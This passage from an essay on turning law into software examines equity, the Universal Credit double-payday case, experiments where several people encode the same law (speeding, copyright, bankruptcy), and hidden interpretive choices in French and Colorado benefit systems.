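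The law itself may also be unjust. Suppose the council excludes people who live in hostels because the councillors don't want them on the buses. A program that refuses them applies the rule as the council intended. The councillors are at fault, and the remedy is to amend the rule or have a court strike it down. An encoder who quietly made hostel residents eligible would produce a fairer result, but would also take a power that voters gave to the council.

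### Equity

Aristotle explains in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (book V, chapter 10) why even good laws lead to cases like the flood. Laws are general, but on some matters no general statement is right every time. Lawmakers therefore write for the usual case, knowing that the result will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle blames neither the law nor the lawmaker for this, because the difficulty comes from the variety of human affairs. Equity means correcting the law by deciding the case as the lawmaker would have if present, and as the law would have provided if the lawmaker had known of it. He compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

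Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) describes more exactly where general rules go wrong. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because they tend to annoy the guests. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out a guide dog that would lie quietly under the table, and under-inclusive because it lets in a screeching parrot. Equity helps more with the guide dog than with the parrot. A judge can excuse someone from a rule, but extending the rule to people it doesn't mention may deny them fair warning, as Justice Holmes held about the stolen aeroplane.

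A New York inheritance case shows how much judges can disagree about when to make an exception. According to City Tech OpenLab's *Riggs v. Palmer (1889)* (2024), a teaching page with the opening of the judgment, Francis Palmer made a will in August 1880. He left small sums to his two daughters and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. Elmer knew this. When his grandfather showed signs of changing the will, Elmer, then sixteen, poisoned him and claimed the property. An encoder might have written the law of wills like this:

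`inherits if will valid AND testator dead AND named in will AND NOT revoked`

Elmer met every condition. In *Preston v. Palmer*, the New York Supreme Court, a lower court despite its name, reached the same verdict as the formula. The judges suggested that the case might prompt lawmakers to bar murderers from inheriting, but held that they couldn't do so themselves. The state's highest court reversed this in 1889, in *Riggs v. Palmer*. Judge Earl asked, much as Aristotle had, what the lawmakers would have said about the case if asked. Judge Gray dissented because the legislature had already set out the ways a will could be revoked, and murder was not one of them. The Historical Society of the New York Courts calls the ruling a bedrock principle of New York law.

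How to classify the program's mistake therefore depends on the date. In 1888 an encoder who let Elmer inherit would have followed the words of the statute, with two courts in agreement. By 1890 the same code would have been a misreading of New York law. The encoder could then add the atom `beneficiary murdered testator`, but would soon need to know whether it covers a drunk driver who kills a passenger and is named in the passenger's will.

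### Two salaries in one month

In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (Court of Appeal, 2020), four mothers challenged how a computer calculated their Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Their awards rose and fell by hundreds of pounds even though their jobs and wages stayed the same.

The Department for Work and Pensions calculates Universal Credit for an "assessment period", a month that begins on the date of the claim. The computer adds up the wages the employer has reported to the tax authority during that month. Parents can earn a certain sum, the work allowance, without losing any benefit. Each pound earned above that reduced the award by 63 pence. Regulation 54 required the calculation "to be based on the actual amounts received in that period".

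Danielle Johnson claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. The school where she served lunches paid her £472 on the last working day of the month. June 2018 ended on a Saturday, so her pay arrived on Friday 29 June, in the same period as her pay of 31 May. The table applies the rules to her wage, using a maximum award of £950 and the judgment's figure of £192 for the 2018 work allowance.

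| Assessment period | Paydays | Wages counted | Reduction | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April – 30 May | 30 April | £472 | £176 | £774 |
| 31 May – 29 June | 31 May, 29 June | £944 | £474 | £476 |
| 30 June – 30 July | none | £0 | £0 | £950 |
| 31 July – 30 August | 31 July | £472 | £176 | £774 |

If the pay of 29 June had counted in the next period, the two middle awards would have been £774 each, or £1,547 together. Instead they come to £1,426. The £121 difference is 63 per cent of a second work allowance, which she couldn't use in a month without wages. In 2018 a claimant with these dates had four such months and lost about £484 over the year. Johnson put her own loss at about £500.

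The swings also did harm. Claire Woods, another of the four, received only £65 for one period, and Erin Barrett fell about £1,800 behind with her rent. Woods's sister, who claimed in the middle of the month, never had the problem. Woods closed her claim to restart it on a better date, but she got her old dates back because only a gap of more than six months would have changed them. Two of the women asked their employers for a different payday, and both employers refused.

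The rule could also pay too much. A parent with the same maximum who earned £2,000 a month would normally receive nothing. If two salaries fell in one period and none in the next, that parent could receive the full £950 for the second period. The department acknowledged that some households might gain in this way, according to *Minutes of the meeting held on 7 October 2020* (2020) from the Social Security Advisory Committee, which reviews draft benefit rules. The rule was therefore both over- and under-inclusive relative to its purpose of topping up low wages.

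### Two courts and two grounds

The women had argued that the result was irrational and discriminatory. In January 2019 two High Court judges decided the case on whether the department had misread regulation 54, a point the judges had raised themselves. They stressed that the calculation had to be "based on" the amounts received, which need not mean equal to them, and that it concerned earnings "in respect of" the period. The department therefore had to start with the wages received and adjust the figure where it clearly didn't reflect the earnings for that period. On this reading, the program had misapplied the law.

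In June 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected that reading, "with some reluctance", as Lady Justice Rose put it. Regulation 54 covers every kind of paid work, including a salesman's bonus for six months of good results and a builder's lump sum at the end of a job. The High Court had given no test for deciding which of these payments to move to another month. Rose thought ministers had worded the regulation to avoid such inquiries, so that a computer could calculate the awards. The phrase "based on" had a simpler explanation, since other regulations require deductions for items such as expenses and pension contributions.

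So the program had applied the regulation correctly, but the women still won. All three judges held that the minister had acted irrationally by failing to add an exception for them. This test is very hard to meet in English law, because a claimant must show that no reasonable minister could have made the same choice. The department was at fault for the rule it had made, and the remedy was to make a new one.

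The Court of Appeal left regulation 54 as it was and told the minister to find a solution. It did not treat the case as one for equity in Aristotle's sense, where somebody bends the rule for one person. It required a change only for monthly salaries that arrived early because of a weekend or bank holiday. Under the High Court's reading, people with bonuses and lump sums could also have demanded adjustments.

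The department argued that assessment periods were never meant to match calendar months, that the system needed clear lines, and that a computer had to be able to calculate awards without help from officials. Rose replied that the department had chosen monthly periods because most people are paid monthly, and that the regulations already made exceptions to their clear lines, for example for payments to victims of the 2017 Manchester bombing. The department put great weight on automation, partly because of cost. The computer system had cost £1.3 billion by September 2018, and officials estimated that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million. Correcting one award by hand would take an hour and a half, so doing this for the 85,000 people who might be affected would occupy about 75 officials for a year. Rose accepted that the system was enormously complex, but not that nobody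 could adapt it, since weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead and a program could look for two similar payments close to the end of a period. She also observed that the department had amended the regulations many times before without disabling the system.

The evidence also showed how such a choice can go unnoticed. In January 2012 the responsible minister wanted monthly-paid claimants to be able to align their assessment periods with their paydays, but the idea was dropped after further work. Rose found no evidence that anyone had told ministers about early paydays. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers attributes the double counting to the design of the computer system, while the court found the fault in the regulations. The two explanations are compatible because the department had written the regulations for a computer to apply.

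### What changed afterwards

Under *The Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020), which took effect on 16 November 2020, the minister "may" count a regular monthly payment in a different period if an employer reports two in the same one. At first officials did this by hand and relied largely on claimants to report the problem. The Social Security Advisory Committee warned that many people could still miss out. It asked how many people needed a correction and how many received one, but the department said it lacked the data.

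The department has since automated most of the work. *Universal Credit* (Rutley, 2022), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, described a system that found double payments for a case manager to correct. By April 2026 the computer was finding and correcting most of them, according to *Universal Credit* (Timms, 2026). Staff still have to correct by hand the small number of cases it misses, typically where pay follows an irregular pattern or employers report it differently.

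The new regulations did not cover earlier months. A hospital records assistant who claimed in January 2020 received no Universal Credit for four periods because the system counted two wage payments in each. A tribunal upheld those decisions in August 2021, more than a year after the ruling in Johnson's case. Judge Wright set them aside in the Upper Tribunal's *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023) and ordered the department to decide again without the unlawful calculation. He also noted that officials had apparently overridden the computer by hand for Johnson herself, although the department had always said the system couldn't make such adjustments.

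The ruling has limits. Hall reports in *UC* that in October 2021 the Court of Appeal refused to find a related rule irrational. Under that rule, a woman who worked enough hours to escape the benefit cap, a ceiling on total benefits, was still subject to it because her employer paid her every four weeks instead of monthly.

### The case for rigid rules

A rule that nobody can bend has advantages. Two people with the same facts receive the same verdict, and both can work it out in advance. An official who dislikes hostel residents can't find a reason to refuse one of them a bus pass that the rule allows. When officials have to use their judgment, verdicts can vary widely, as they did under Britain's old pension for married women, where adjudicators disagreed about "normal household duties".

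Schauer argues that following a rule that is sometimes wrong can still be better overall, because the people who would depart from it also make mistakes. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 20 of 1,000 cases. If officials who may depart from it correct 15 of these but wrongly make exceptions in 40 others, there are 45 mistakes instead of 20.

English courts accept this kind of reasoning. In an earlier case about legal aid fees, which Rose quotes, the government used the number of pages of evidence as a proxy for the difficulty of a criminal case. The judges held that underpaying for some cases was not unfair if overpaying for others offset it. A rough rule is much easier to defend when its errors even out for each person than when the same people always lose. The errors can even out for a law firm with hundreds of cases, but Claire Woods lost a work allowance each time, while her sister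 lost none.

Lord Justice Underhill, who agreed with Rose, set out roughly when a hard result becomes unlawful. He accepted that a workable benefit system needs clear lines and that some people will suffer from them. But early paydays were common and predictable, their effect was arbitrary and severe, and claimants could do nothing to avoid it. An exception would have left the principle of counting monthly receipts intact. The man at the flooded town hall meets only some of these conditions. Floods are rare, and a council could reasonably leave his case to an official.

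### What automation removes

Some laws are tolerable only because nobody enforces them fully. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) argues that lawmakers often write rules on the unstated assumption that police and judges will be lenient. The paper divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. A red-light camera system can automate all three by photographing the car, looking up its owner and posting the fine. Each step used to give a person the chance to let the driver off. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues propose that whoever automates one stage should deliberately preserve human judgment and inefficiency in another.

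Their theory is about punishment, where delay usually helps the person concerned, unlike in a benefit office. Scarce police time also doesn't guarantee mercy, since officers may spend it on people they already distrust. It therefore seems more important to preserve the power to make exceptions than to preserve slowness.

Diver calls the unreflective rule-following that code can impose on people "computational legalism". One result is that a program repeats the same mistake for everyone in the same position. In Johnson's case, the number of people affected was uncertain. The figure of 85,000 came up in court, while the Department for Work and Pensions' *Explanatory Memorandum to the Universal Credit (Earned Income) Amendment Regulations 2020* (2020) put it at under 1 per cent of working claimants. Because the error was identical each time, it was easier to correct than thousands of separate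 misjudgments would have been. Four women could establish it for everybody, and one change to the code now corrects most cases.

Automation can also make it harder to appeal. *You reap what you code* (2023), a report by the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), which represented three of the women, explains that claimants need an identifiable decision before they can challenge an award. But the law doesn't require a decision when the computer changes an award because of new wage data, though claimants can ask for one if they dispute the data. This right didn't suit Johnson's case, because her wage data were correct and she was disputing the rule. She went to court in April 2018, and the regulations did not change until November 2020.

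### Sending exceptional cases to a person

Some unjust verdicts would remain even if the program decided only routine cases and referred the rest to an official, as the German trial plans to do where the law allows discretion. Referral would not have helped Johnson, because regulation 54 gave nobody any discretion. It would not have stopped Elmer Palmer either, because his claim had the same atoms as any ordinary inheritance, just as the memorial truck had the same atoms as a family car.

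Referral can fail even where the law provides for exceptions. To receive Universal Credit, people must accept a "claimant commitment", a list of their duties, usually by completing a task in their online account. The law excuses them if exceptional circumstances make this unreasonable. CPAG reports that the department refused 6 per cent of claims in 2022 because the claimant hadn't accepted the commitment. One of these claims came from a man who had cared for his mother until she died. He attended the interview, then lost his phone and missed the message about the online task. On the screen, his unfinished task looked the same as one a claimant had ignored.

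Speaking to an official isn't always enough. A single mother who couldn't get into her account phoned the department twice, but neither official offered to let her accept the commitment by phone, and her award ended. Such cases show that officials need to recognise when an exception is needed, as well as have the power to make one. CPAG collects them from welfare advisers, so they don't show how common the problem is.

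Some exceptional cases show up in the data, such as two salaries from one employer in one period, which a computer can easily find once somebody thinks to look for them. For the others, the best signal is usually an objection from someone affected. Francis Palmer's daughters knew about the murder and sued. But people object only if they realise something is wrong, and Johnson learned only later that claiming on another day would have avoided the problem. An office could therefore also have officials check a random sample of ordinary-looking verdicts. If 1 per cent of working claimants had double pay, a sample of 500 would include about five of them, and an official might well ask why the award of a woman with a steady job had doubled in a month. The same sample would almost certainly miss a case as rare as Elmer Palmer's.

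## What happens when different people encode the same law

A single program shows little about which of its results depended on who encoded the law. Researchers can find out by having several people encode the same law separately and comparing their programs. They have done this with speed limits, copyright and bankruptcy.

### Speeding tickets for one commute

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested how programmers encode a speed limit, which looks easy because a car is either above the limit or it isn't. They gave 52 programmers the same driving data and had each write a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, at Stanford in April 2013, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013).

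Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the set-up. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers added realistic speed limits by hand. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Another group received a written specification and a spoken briefing on it. A computer scientist and an attorney had checked the specification for accuracy. The article does not make clear whether the remaining group also had the specification.

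For the same hour of driving, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every speed reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. To see how this can happen, suppose the limit is 45 mph and a sensor takes one reading a second. The driver does 48 mph for 30 seconds, slows to 45 for five seconds, and then does 52 for 20 seconds.

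| What the program counts as one offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 50 |
| Each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |
| Each unbroken stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

Under the rule that counts readings, a sensor that takes ten readings a second would produce 500 tickets for the same drive. Under the rule that counts stretches, a driver whose speed wavers around the limit gets a ticket each time it rises above 45, while one who drives at 80 the whole way gets only one.

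Shay and her co-authors noted that the programmers had to choose, among other things, the unit of counting and whether more time above the limit should make the offence more serious. An officer with a speed gun seldom faces either question, because the gun doesn't track a car continuously. The tolerance in the last two rows of the table is also a choice. According to Ars Technica, most police officers allow drivers 5 to 10 mph over the posted limit, although the limit itself includes no such margin. One reason to allow a margin is that the Prius in the experiment exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

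The wide range of results includes both defensible readings of the law and poor ones. Few judges would treat 50 seconds of speeding as 50 offences, and a programmer who had asked a lawyer would probably not have written that rule. Some of the students who followed the letter of the law noticed that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. The researchers recommend that legislators or the police write a detailed specification and test the software rigorously. A specification can make 52 programs more alike, but whoever writes it still has to decide what counts as one offence.

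### Counting shared atoms and rules

The three encoders in the Australian copyright experiment had legal training and had already worked together on a larger project. They encoded for up to seven and a half hours a week over two weeks in late 2020, using Turnip, a language for defeasible logic.

In the first week the encoders worked on four exceptions to copyright infringement, without contacting each other. They started the second week with a two-hour online meeting, where they drafted a shared file of atoms. They then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. They could consult the shared file but not change it.

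A program compared each pair of encoders' versions by dividing the number of atoms that appeared in both by the average number of atoms in the two. If one encoder wrote 40 atoms and another wrote 60, and 10 appeared in both, the similarity would be 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent. The program did the same for rules. The research team then cleaned the files by hand and ran the comparison again.

| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
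|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

Most of the cleaning was clerical or technical. The team standardised the capital letters in the atoms' names, deleted words such as "the" and "a", put verbs into the present tense and repaired rules that would not run. These changes alone raised the similarity of the first week's atoms from about 4 to about 40 per cent, which means that much of the original disagreement was about spelling and grammar rather than law.

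The rise from the first week to the second is harder to interpret. The team took it as support for its hypothesis that encoders who agree on the main atoms beforehand produce more similar code. The hypothesis is plausible, and partly guaranteed to hold, because people who copy names from one file will use the same names. But the encoders worked on different sections each week, and the second set may have been easier to divide into atoms. They also had a week's practice by then. The team warns that the atoms and rules of the two weeks are not directly comparable, and that three participants are too few to generalise from.

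Even after the meeting and the cleaning, fewer than two in five rules matched. This sounds alarming, but the measure compares text and not meaning. Turnip uses `|` for "or" and `=>` for "then", so an encoder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule:

`A | B => C`

Another encoder can write it as two:

`A => C`
`B => C`

Both versions return the same verdict for every combination of facts, but they share no rules, so their similarity is 0 per cent.

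The measure can also miss a disagreement. The two encodings of the data-retention rule, with its missing "or", have the same three atoms, so their atoms are 100 per cent similar, but they produce opposite answers for the hospital about its patient's records.

Sometimes a difference that looks stylistic changes the verdict only when a fact is missing. One provision in the experiment gives copyright owners a right over commercial rental but excludes computer programs. One encoder wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions. Another wrote a general rule and an exception that overrides it. The research team considered both encodings technically sound, and both give the same result when it is known whether the work is a program. If nobody has entered that fact, the results differ. In defeasible logic a rule applies only once all its conditions have been shown to hold,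 so the single rule gives the owner no rental right. The general rule grants the right because nothing has triggered the exception. The encoders had chosen different defaults for missing information, perhaps without intending to.

### Fifteen tools for one bankruptcy law

To compare verdicts, researchers have to run the finished programs on the same cases. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, did this with part of the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy cancels many of a person's debts, but the Code lists some that survive. The excerpt covered three kinds:

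- debts from fraud, embezzlement or theft;
- domestic support, such as child support and alimony;
- student debts, unless repaying them would impose "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

Fifteen teams each had up to five hours to build a web page that asks people about their situation and predicts whether the excerpt applies to them. Five teams had one programmer, four had two, and six paired a programmer with a law student who had professional legal experience. The programmers were advanced students or recent graduates who had worked in industry.

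One part of the task had an undisputed answer. Courts consider each kind of debt separately, so someone who owes both child support and a student loan needs advice about both. Escher and colleagues tested the tools on invented debtors with different combinations of debts. Only two of the fifteen tools, one built by a pair of programmers and the other by a mixed team, handled these combinations correctly and completely.

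Some programmers thought that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. When a user reported owing child support, their tools skipped the questions about other debts, so a parent struggling with a student loan would not learn that a court might cancel it. Several teams thought that people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this "doesn't seem right", but concluded that it seemed to be what the text meant.

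The law students made no false statements when they discussed the law directly, and several explained the three kinds of debt correctly. Yet five of the six mixed teams built faulty tools. Mistakes often arose as the teams turned the explanation into code. Most of the law students wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their partner to follow. Some outlines didn't specify what should happen after a "yes", so the programmer guessed. One flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud, and the programmer added and removed some of its paths while coding. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

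Both successful teams had discussed the law at length. In the pair of programmers, one at first thought the three kinds of debt depended on each other. The other looked up the section, found an explanation by a consumer organisation and argued for the right reading. In the successful mixed team, the law student read aloud from court decisions, asked how the code worked and eventually wrote the instructions in a form close to code.

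Escher and colleagues conclude that adding a legal expert did not lower the rate of error, but their sample is too small to show this firmly. One correct tool out of six, against one out of nine, is compatible with lawyers helping a good deal or not at all. The result is better evidence that having a lawyer on the team is not enough by itself.

### Two words that courts dispute

US courts disagree about what "undue hardship" means. Most appeals courts apply the Brunner standard, which requires debtors to prove that they couldn't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The appeals courts for two regions use a more lenient test that lets judges weigh all the circumstances. An encoder who writes one test for the whole country therefore applies the wrong test to debtors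 in some regions.

None of the nine teams of programmers recognised "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six simply asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship. Two borrowed a definition from disability law, where it refers to hardship for employers. One left the phrase out, so its tool treated all student debt as impossible to cancel. Members of three teams had come across the Brunner standard online but didn't use it.

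All six law students saw the problem. One team had its tool send users to a lawyer. The other five made the courts' standards more precise, which also made them harsher. Several replaced the "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, which Escher and colleagues put at $30,000 for a household of four. A family of four with $31,000 would fail that test, although many courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. Another team asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have been more generous, allowing debtors to spend a little on a pet or on watching television.

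Escher and colleagues suggest that turning vague law into code may make it stricter, and call for research on other areas of law. The law students thought that computers need sharp categories, and one preferred the Brunner standard because it was more specific. But a precise threshold can also be generous, since twice the poverty line is as easy to program as the poverty line itself. A study of five teams and one phrase can't show whether the harshness came from coding or from the students' ideas about bankruptcy law.

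After finishing, 16 of the 19 programmers and four of the six law students said they would put their tool on a website that gives legal advice. Fifteen programmers would also let court clerks without legal training use it to decide cases, but none of the law students would. Two programmers who had discussed the law at length with their partners also said no to this.

The teams were small, had only a few hours, and did not have to test systematically. Escher and colleagues think these conditions resemble those of non-profit projects and hackathons, where teams build software in a day or two. They warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long experience, such as makers of tax software.

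### A team that listed its doubts

A longer project shows how encoders can record a doubt before they resolve it. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) describe how they encoded a 2019 Australian law that requires companies issuing financial products to specify which consumers each product is for. Three legally trained research assistants wrote the code, starting in 2021, in a commercially funded project with the company Realta Logic. Because they produced a single joint encoding, the project is a case study rather than a comparison.

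The work had four steps:

1. The encoders followed the literal wording as far as they could and listed every provision that it did not settle.
2. They and the academics on the project collected other material that bore on each doubt.
3. Realta decided how to resolve it.
4. The encoders wrote the decision into the code.

No court had yet interpreted the law, so Realta relied largely on the financial regulator's published guidance and its own experience of what businesses need. Australian courts have held that such guidance has no legal effect, although it helps companies predict how the regulator will behave. It is therefore a sensible basis for compliance software but a weaker one for a program that decides people's rights.

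Burdon and colleagues sort the approaches using a scheme by the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. People with a technocratic mindset, which Burdon and colleagues link to literal reading, look for a technical solution. Those with a coherentist mindset try to keep the code consistent with the rest of the law, and those with a regulatory-instrumental mindset ask what will achieve the policy. Burdon and colleagues found each approach insufficient alone and combined them, but accepted that another team might combine them differently. The labels help a team explain a choice, but they don't determine which approach should prevail when two conflict.

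Some choices that looked purely technical required legal judgment. One section concerns conduct that "caused", or is likely to cause, a group of people to suffer loss or damage. An encoder can write this as one long atom or as four short ones that pair "caused" or "likely to cause" with "loss" or "damage". The team decided to split an atom only where leaving it whole would make the code legally inaccurate. This policy is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing whether "loss" and "damage" differ in law.

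Another section requires firms to keep several items of information about the distribution of a product. The team considered two versions, shown here in simplified form:

- One duty: `if A AND B AND C, there is information`, and `if there is information, record it`
- Separate duties: `if A, record A`; `if B, record B`; `if C, record C`

Burdon and colleagues say that the version with one duty creates the obligation, but object that little in the code connects the information with the duty to record it. They chose separate duties. The two versions can also give different results. Suppose the items to be recorded were sales, complaints and refunds, and nobody had complained about a product. In the version with one duty, the condition for "information" is not met, so the firm does not have to record even its sales. With separate duties, it must still record the sales and refunds.

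### Six steps for reading a statute

The copyright team proposes a procedure for such choices called "legal alignment", which follows the way Australian courts interpret statutes. For example, if an invented market licence lets traders sell "fruit, vegetables and other produce" and a trader wants to sell honey, the question is whether honey counts as "other produce".

1. *Read the text* and pick out the key conditions. In ordinary English "produce" might well include honey.
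2. *Read the rest of the Act*, including its definitions, and other permitted material such as court decisions. Suppose a later clause requires cold storage for "animal produce". This suggests that "produce" by itself isn't limited to plants.
3. *Consider the purpose.* If the licence exists to help local farmers sell their goods, this also favours honey.
4. *If the meaning is still unclear, apply the canons of construction*, traditional guides to reading statutes. One of them limits general words at the end of a list to things of the same kind as the items before them. Fruit and vegetables are plants, which counts against honey.
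5. *Return to the text*, decide what it means and start writing the code.
6. *Test the code* against cases whose results are known. The team recommends starting these tests early, alongside the writing.

The team doesn't expect encoders to take every step each time. For a section defining "Parliament", for example, they need to consider little more than the text, the context and the purpose.

The procedure would prevent many of the mistakes in the bankruptcy study. A programmer who had to read the surrounding Act would be less likely to import a definition from disability law. But two careful encoders could both follow the procedure and still reach different results. One may find the purpose of the market licence clear at the third step and allow honey, while the other may still be in doubt, go on to the canons and exclude it.

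The procedure also cannot settle what a court will decide. The copyright team speaks of "alignment" rather than legal validity because in Australia only the courts can determine conclusively what a statute means. Some questions, such as whether a newspaper's acknowledgement was sufficient, can only be answered on the facts of a particular case. It is unknown whether the procedure makes encoders agree more often, because the team used it only afterwards, to assess what the three participants had written. The participants had been told to encode only the sections, without case law.

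### Different text and different verdicts

The speeding and bankruptcy studies are direct evidence that people who encode the same law can produce different verdicts for the same facts. But most of these encoders had no legal training, and many of the failures in the bankruptcy study were plain mistakes, since no court disputes that the three kinds of debt are separate. How to encode "undue hardship" is closer to a real interpretive choice. A tool that uses the poverty line returns "no" for the family with $31,000, while a tool that repeats the statute's words leaves the family to decide whether its hardship is undue.

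The copyright experiment had more suitable encoders, but its percentages measure differences in text. They can't be converted into a rate of conflicting verdicts, because rules with different text can be equivalent, and even a small difference can change the verdict. None of these studies measured how often competent lawyers' encodings of the same provision return opposite verdicts.

The two readings of the data-retention rule disagree in two rows out of eight, or 25 per cent. The share of people affected is a separate figure that depends on how many patients' files fall into those two rows. The choice of reading will rarely matter if nearly every file falls into the other six, but it will determine the outcome in most cases if most files have passed their retention period and few patients ask for erasure.

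A study that measured verdicts would have to feed the same facts into every encoding. That is hard when the encoders share only 4 per cent of their atoms, so they would need a meeting like the one in the second week. But the meeting would also settle some of the choices the researchers wanted to observe. If one encoder wanted separate atoms for "loss" and "damage" and the others persuaded her to use one, all three encodings would agree on this point, and comparing them would not reveal the earlier disagreement. The researchers would have to record the argument at the meeting as well as the code.

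## Who makes the choices and who can see them

Researchers who study encoders can ask them to write down their arguments, but a benefits office may have no such record. Two programmers may settle the meaning of a word in a short conversation, or one may settle it alone without noticing, and the program is then the only trace of the decision. Merigoux (2022) writes in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that it is up to the programmer to ensure that the program captures "the letter and intent of the law", but programmers seldom have the authority to decide what a law means.

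### Hidden choices, secret code and unreadable code

An interpretive choice is hidden if nobody with legal authority over the rule approved the reading in the program and no record shows that there was an alternative.

Suppose a town gives free school lunches to children who "live with" a parent on benefits. Leo spends weekdays with his mother, who has a job, and long weekends with his father, who is on benefits. The school database has room for one address per child, so the encoder's code checks only that address. Leo's is listed as his mother's, so he pays for his lunch. The town publishes the code, which is short and clear. Anyone who reads it can see that only one address counts, but not whether the council intended this or the encoder just used the available field.

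Code can be secret, meaning outsiders can't obtain it, or unreadable, meaning they can obtain it but can't follow it. Either problem can conceal a choice, but fixing it doesn't reveal who made the choice. The town could also make the choice public while keeping its code secret, by publishing a memo in which the council considers children like Leo and decides that only the main address counts.

Some cases fall in between. A programmer's comment that "weekends could also count" records the alternative, but it doesn't give the choice to exclude weekends any authority. If a council approves the finished program without being told about weekends, it has approved the code but can hardly be said to have approved that choice.

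French law mainly addresses secrecy. According to *France* (2026), an article in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, public bodies must disclose the source code of their algorithms, and people can ask for information about a decision an algorithm helped make. The housing benefit program shows that a duty to disclose code may achieve little.

### Rebuilding French housing benefit

In *Règles, calcul et politique* (2022), Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani set out to compare the official program with the laws it applies. More than 5.5 million recipients receive a total of about €18 billion a year. The rules have accumulated since 1945 and now include six methods of calculation, four formulas and many exceptions.

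The national family benefits fund, CNAF, uses two systems for the calculation. The first, CRISTAL, dates from about 1997. CNAF has published its code, but it is in COBOL, an old programming language, and depends on a software development tool, and the team found it illegible. The second, from about 2018, uses a proprietary language from Oracle, and its code is unpublished. Because the team couldn't read the code of either system, it wrote its own version.

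The three researchers collected 106 pages of statutes and regulations and turned them into about 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours writing code together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. Counting the shared hours once for each person, the work took 220 hours, or about two hours per page of law. The team also contacted CNAF's IT department, which hardly replied, and interviewed ten officials from the government departments for housing, the budget and social security.

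The English abstract of *Rules, Computation and Politics*, the article that resulted from the study, names three types of unnoticed choice: imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. The team gave three examples when it presented the study in October 2022. It did not assign them to types, but they seem to match the three types in order.

The first is a form on which applicants enter a date of conception. This is medical information, and the team thinks CNAF probably asks for it because it makes the calculation easier. If a benefit rises "from the fourth month of pregnancy", a program can easily count the months from this date, but few people know it exactly, so many will enter a guess that the program treats as exact. Doctors also usually count from the last period, about two weeks before conception. A woman may therefore reach the fourth month in March by her doctor's count but in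 April by the program's, and lose a month's increase.

CNAF, for example, simplifies by reducing the range of family situations, which could confuse applicants. If a form offered only "single" and "couple", a separated couple who still share a flat would have to work out which one legally applies to them.

Invisibilization means that a choice is no longer visible. In the example here, a borderline case between two of the housing benefits comes out in the applicant's favour, possibly without anyone noticing.

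This is good evidence that a program in daily use contains choices the public can't trace, but weaker evidence about why CNAF made them, because the team inferred the choices from the forms and its own reconstruction. CNAF may have an old memo in which a lawyer approves the date of conception. If so, that choice would not be hidden under the definition above, although applicants would be no better informed. The study also doesn't show how many people receive a different amount because of these choices.

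### Supervisors without the code

The legal texts also contained mistakes. One government order gave a sum as €459 instead of €59.47, nearly eight times the correct amount, and another lacked a table of figures. Merigoux and colleagues reported both errors, and the government corrected them in an order of 29 July 2022. The researchers concluded that such errors are a normal part of producing legal texts.

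Even a typing error in a law requires the encoder to choose between the published figure and the one the ministry must have meant. Most people would prefer the intended figure, but an encoder who corrects the law without saying so has departed from the text, and the next correction may be less obviously right.

The people who write these regulations are often not lawyers. In the housing ministry they are state engineers, and the regulations resemble technical standards more than political decisions. If CNAF reports that its computers can't implement a rule, the ministry rewrites it. A report by France's Assemblée nationale describes a similar influence in a later reform, which based housing benefit on more recent income. Because the monthly income database was limited, CNAF ended up using three sets of income figures, each for a different period, and the report calls the result a machine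 for creating complexity.

The ministries that supervise CNAF can't access its source code and lack the expertise to inspect or rebuild it. They set targets for improving the system, but CNAF chooses them. So even a conscientious official in the housing ministry can't approve or reject the interpretations of the law in the program. *Rules, Computation and Politics* adds that nobody in the administration has an overview of the field.

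### Colorado's wrong rules

The French choices were small, and at least one helped the applicant, but programmers in Colorado did much more harm. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron describes the Colorado Benefits Management System, which decided who could receive food stamps, public health insurance (Medicaid) and other help. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no federal or state law authorised. Another refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, contrary to Colorado law.

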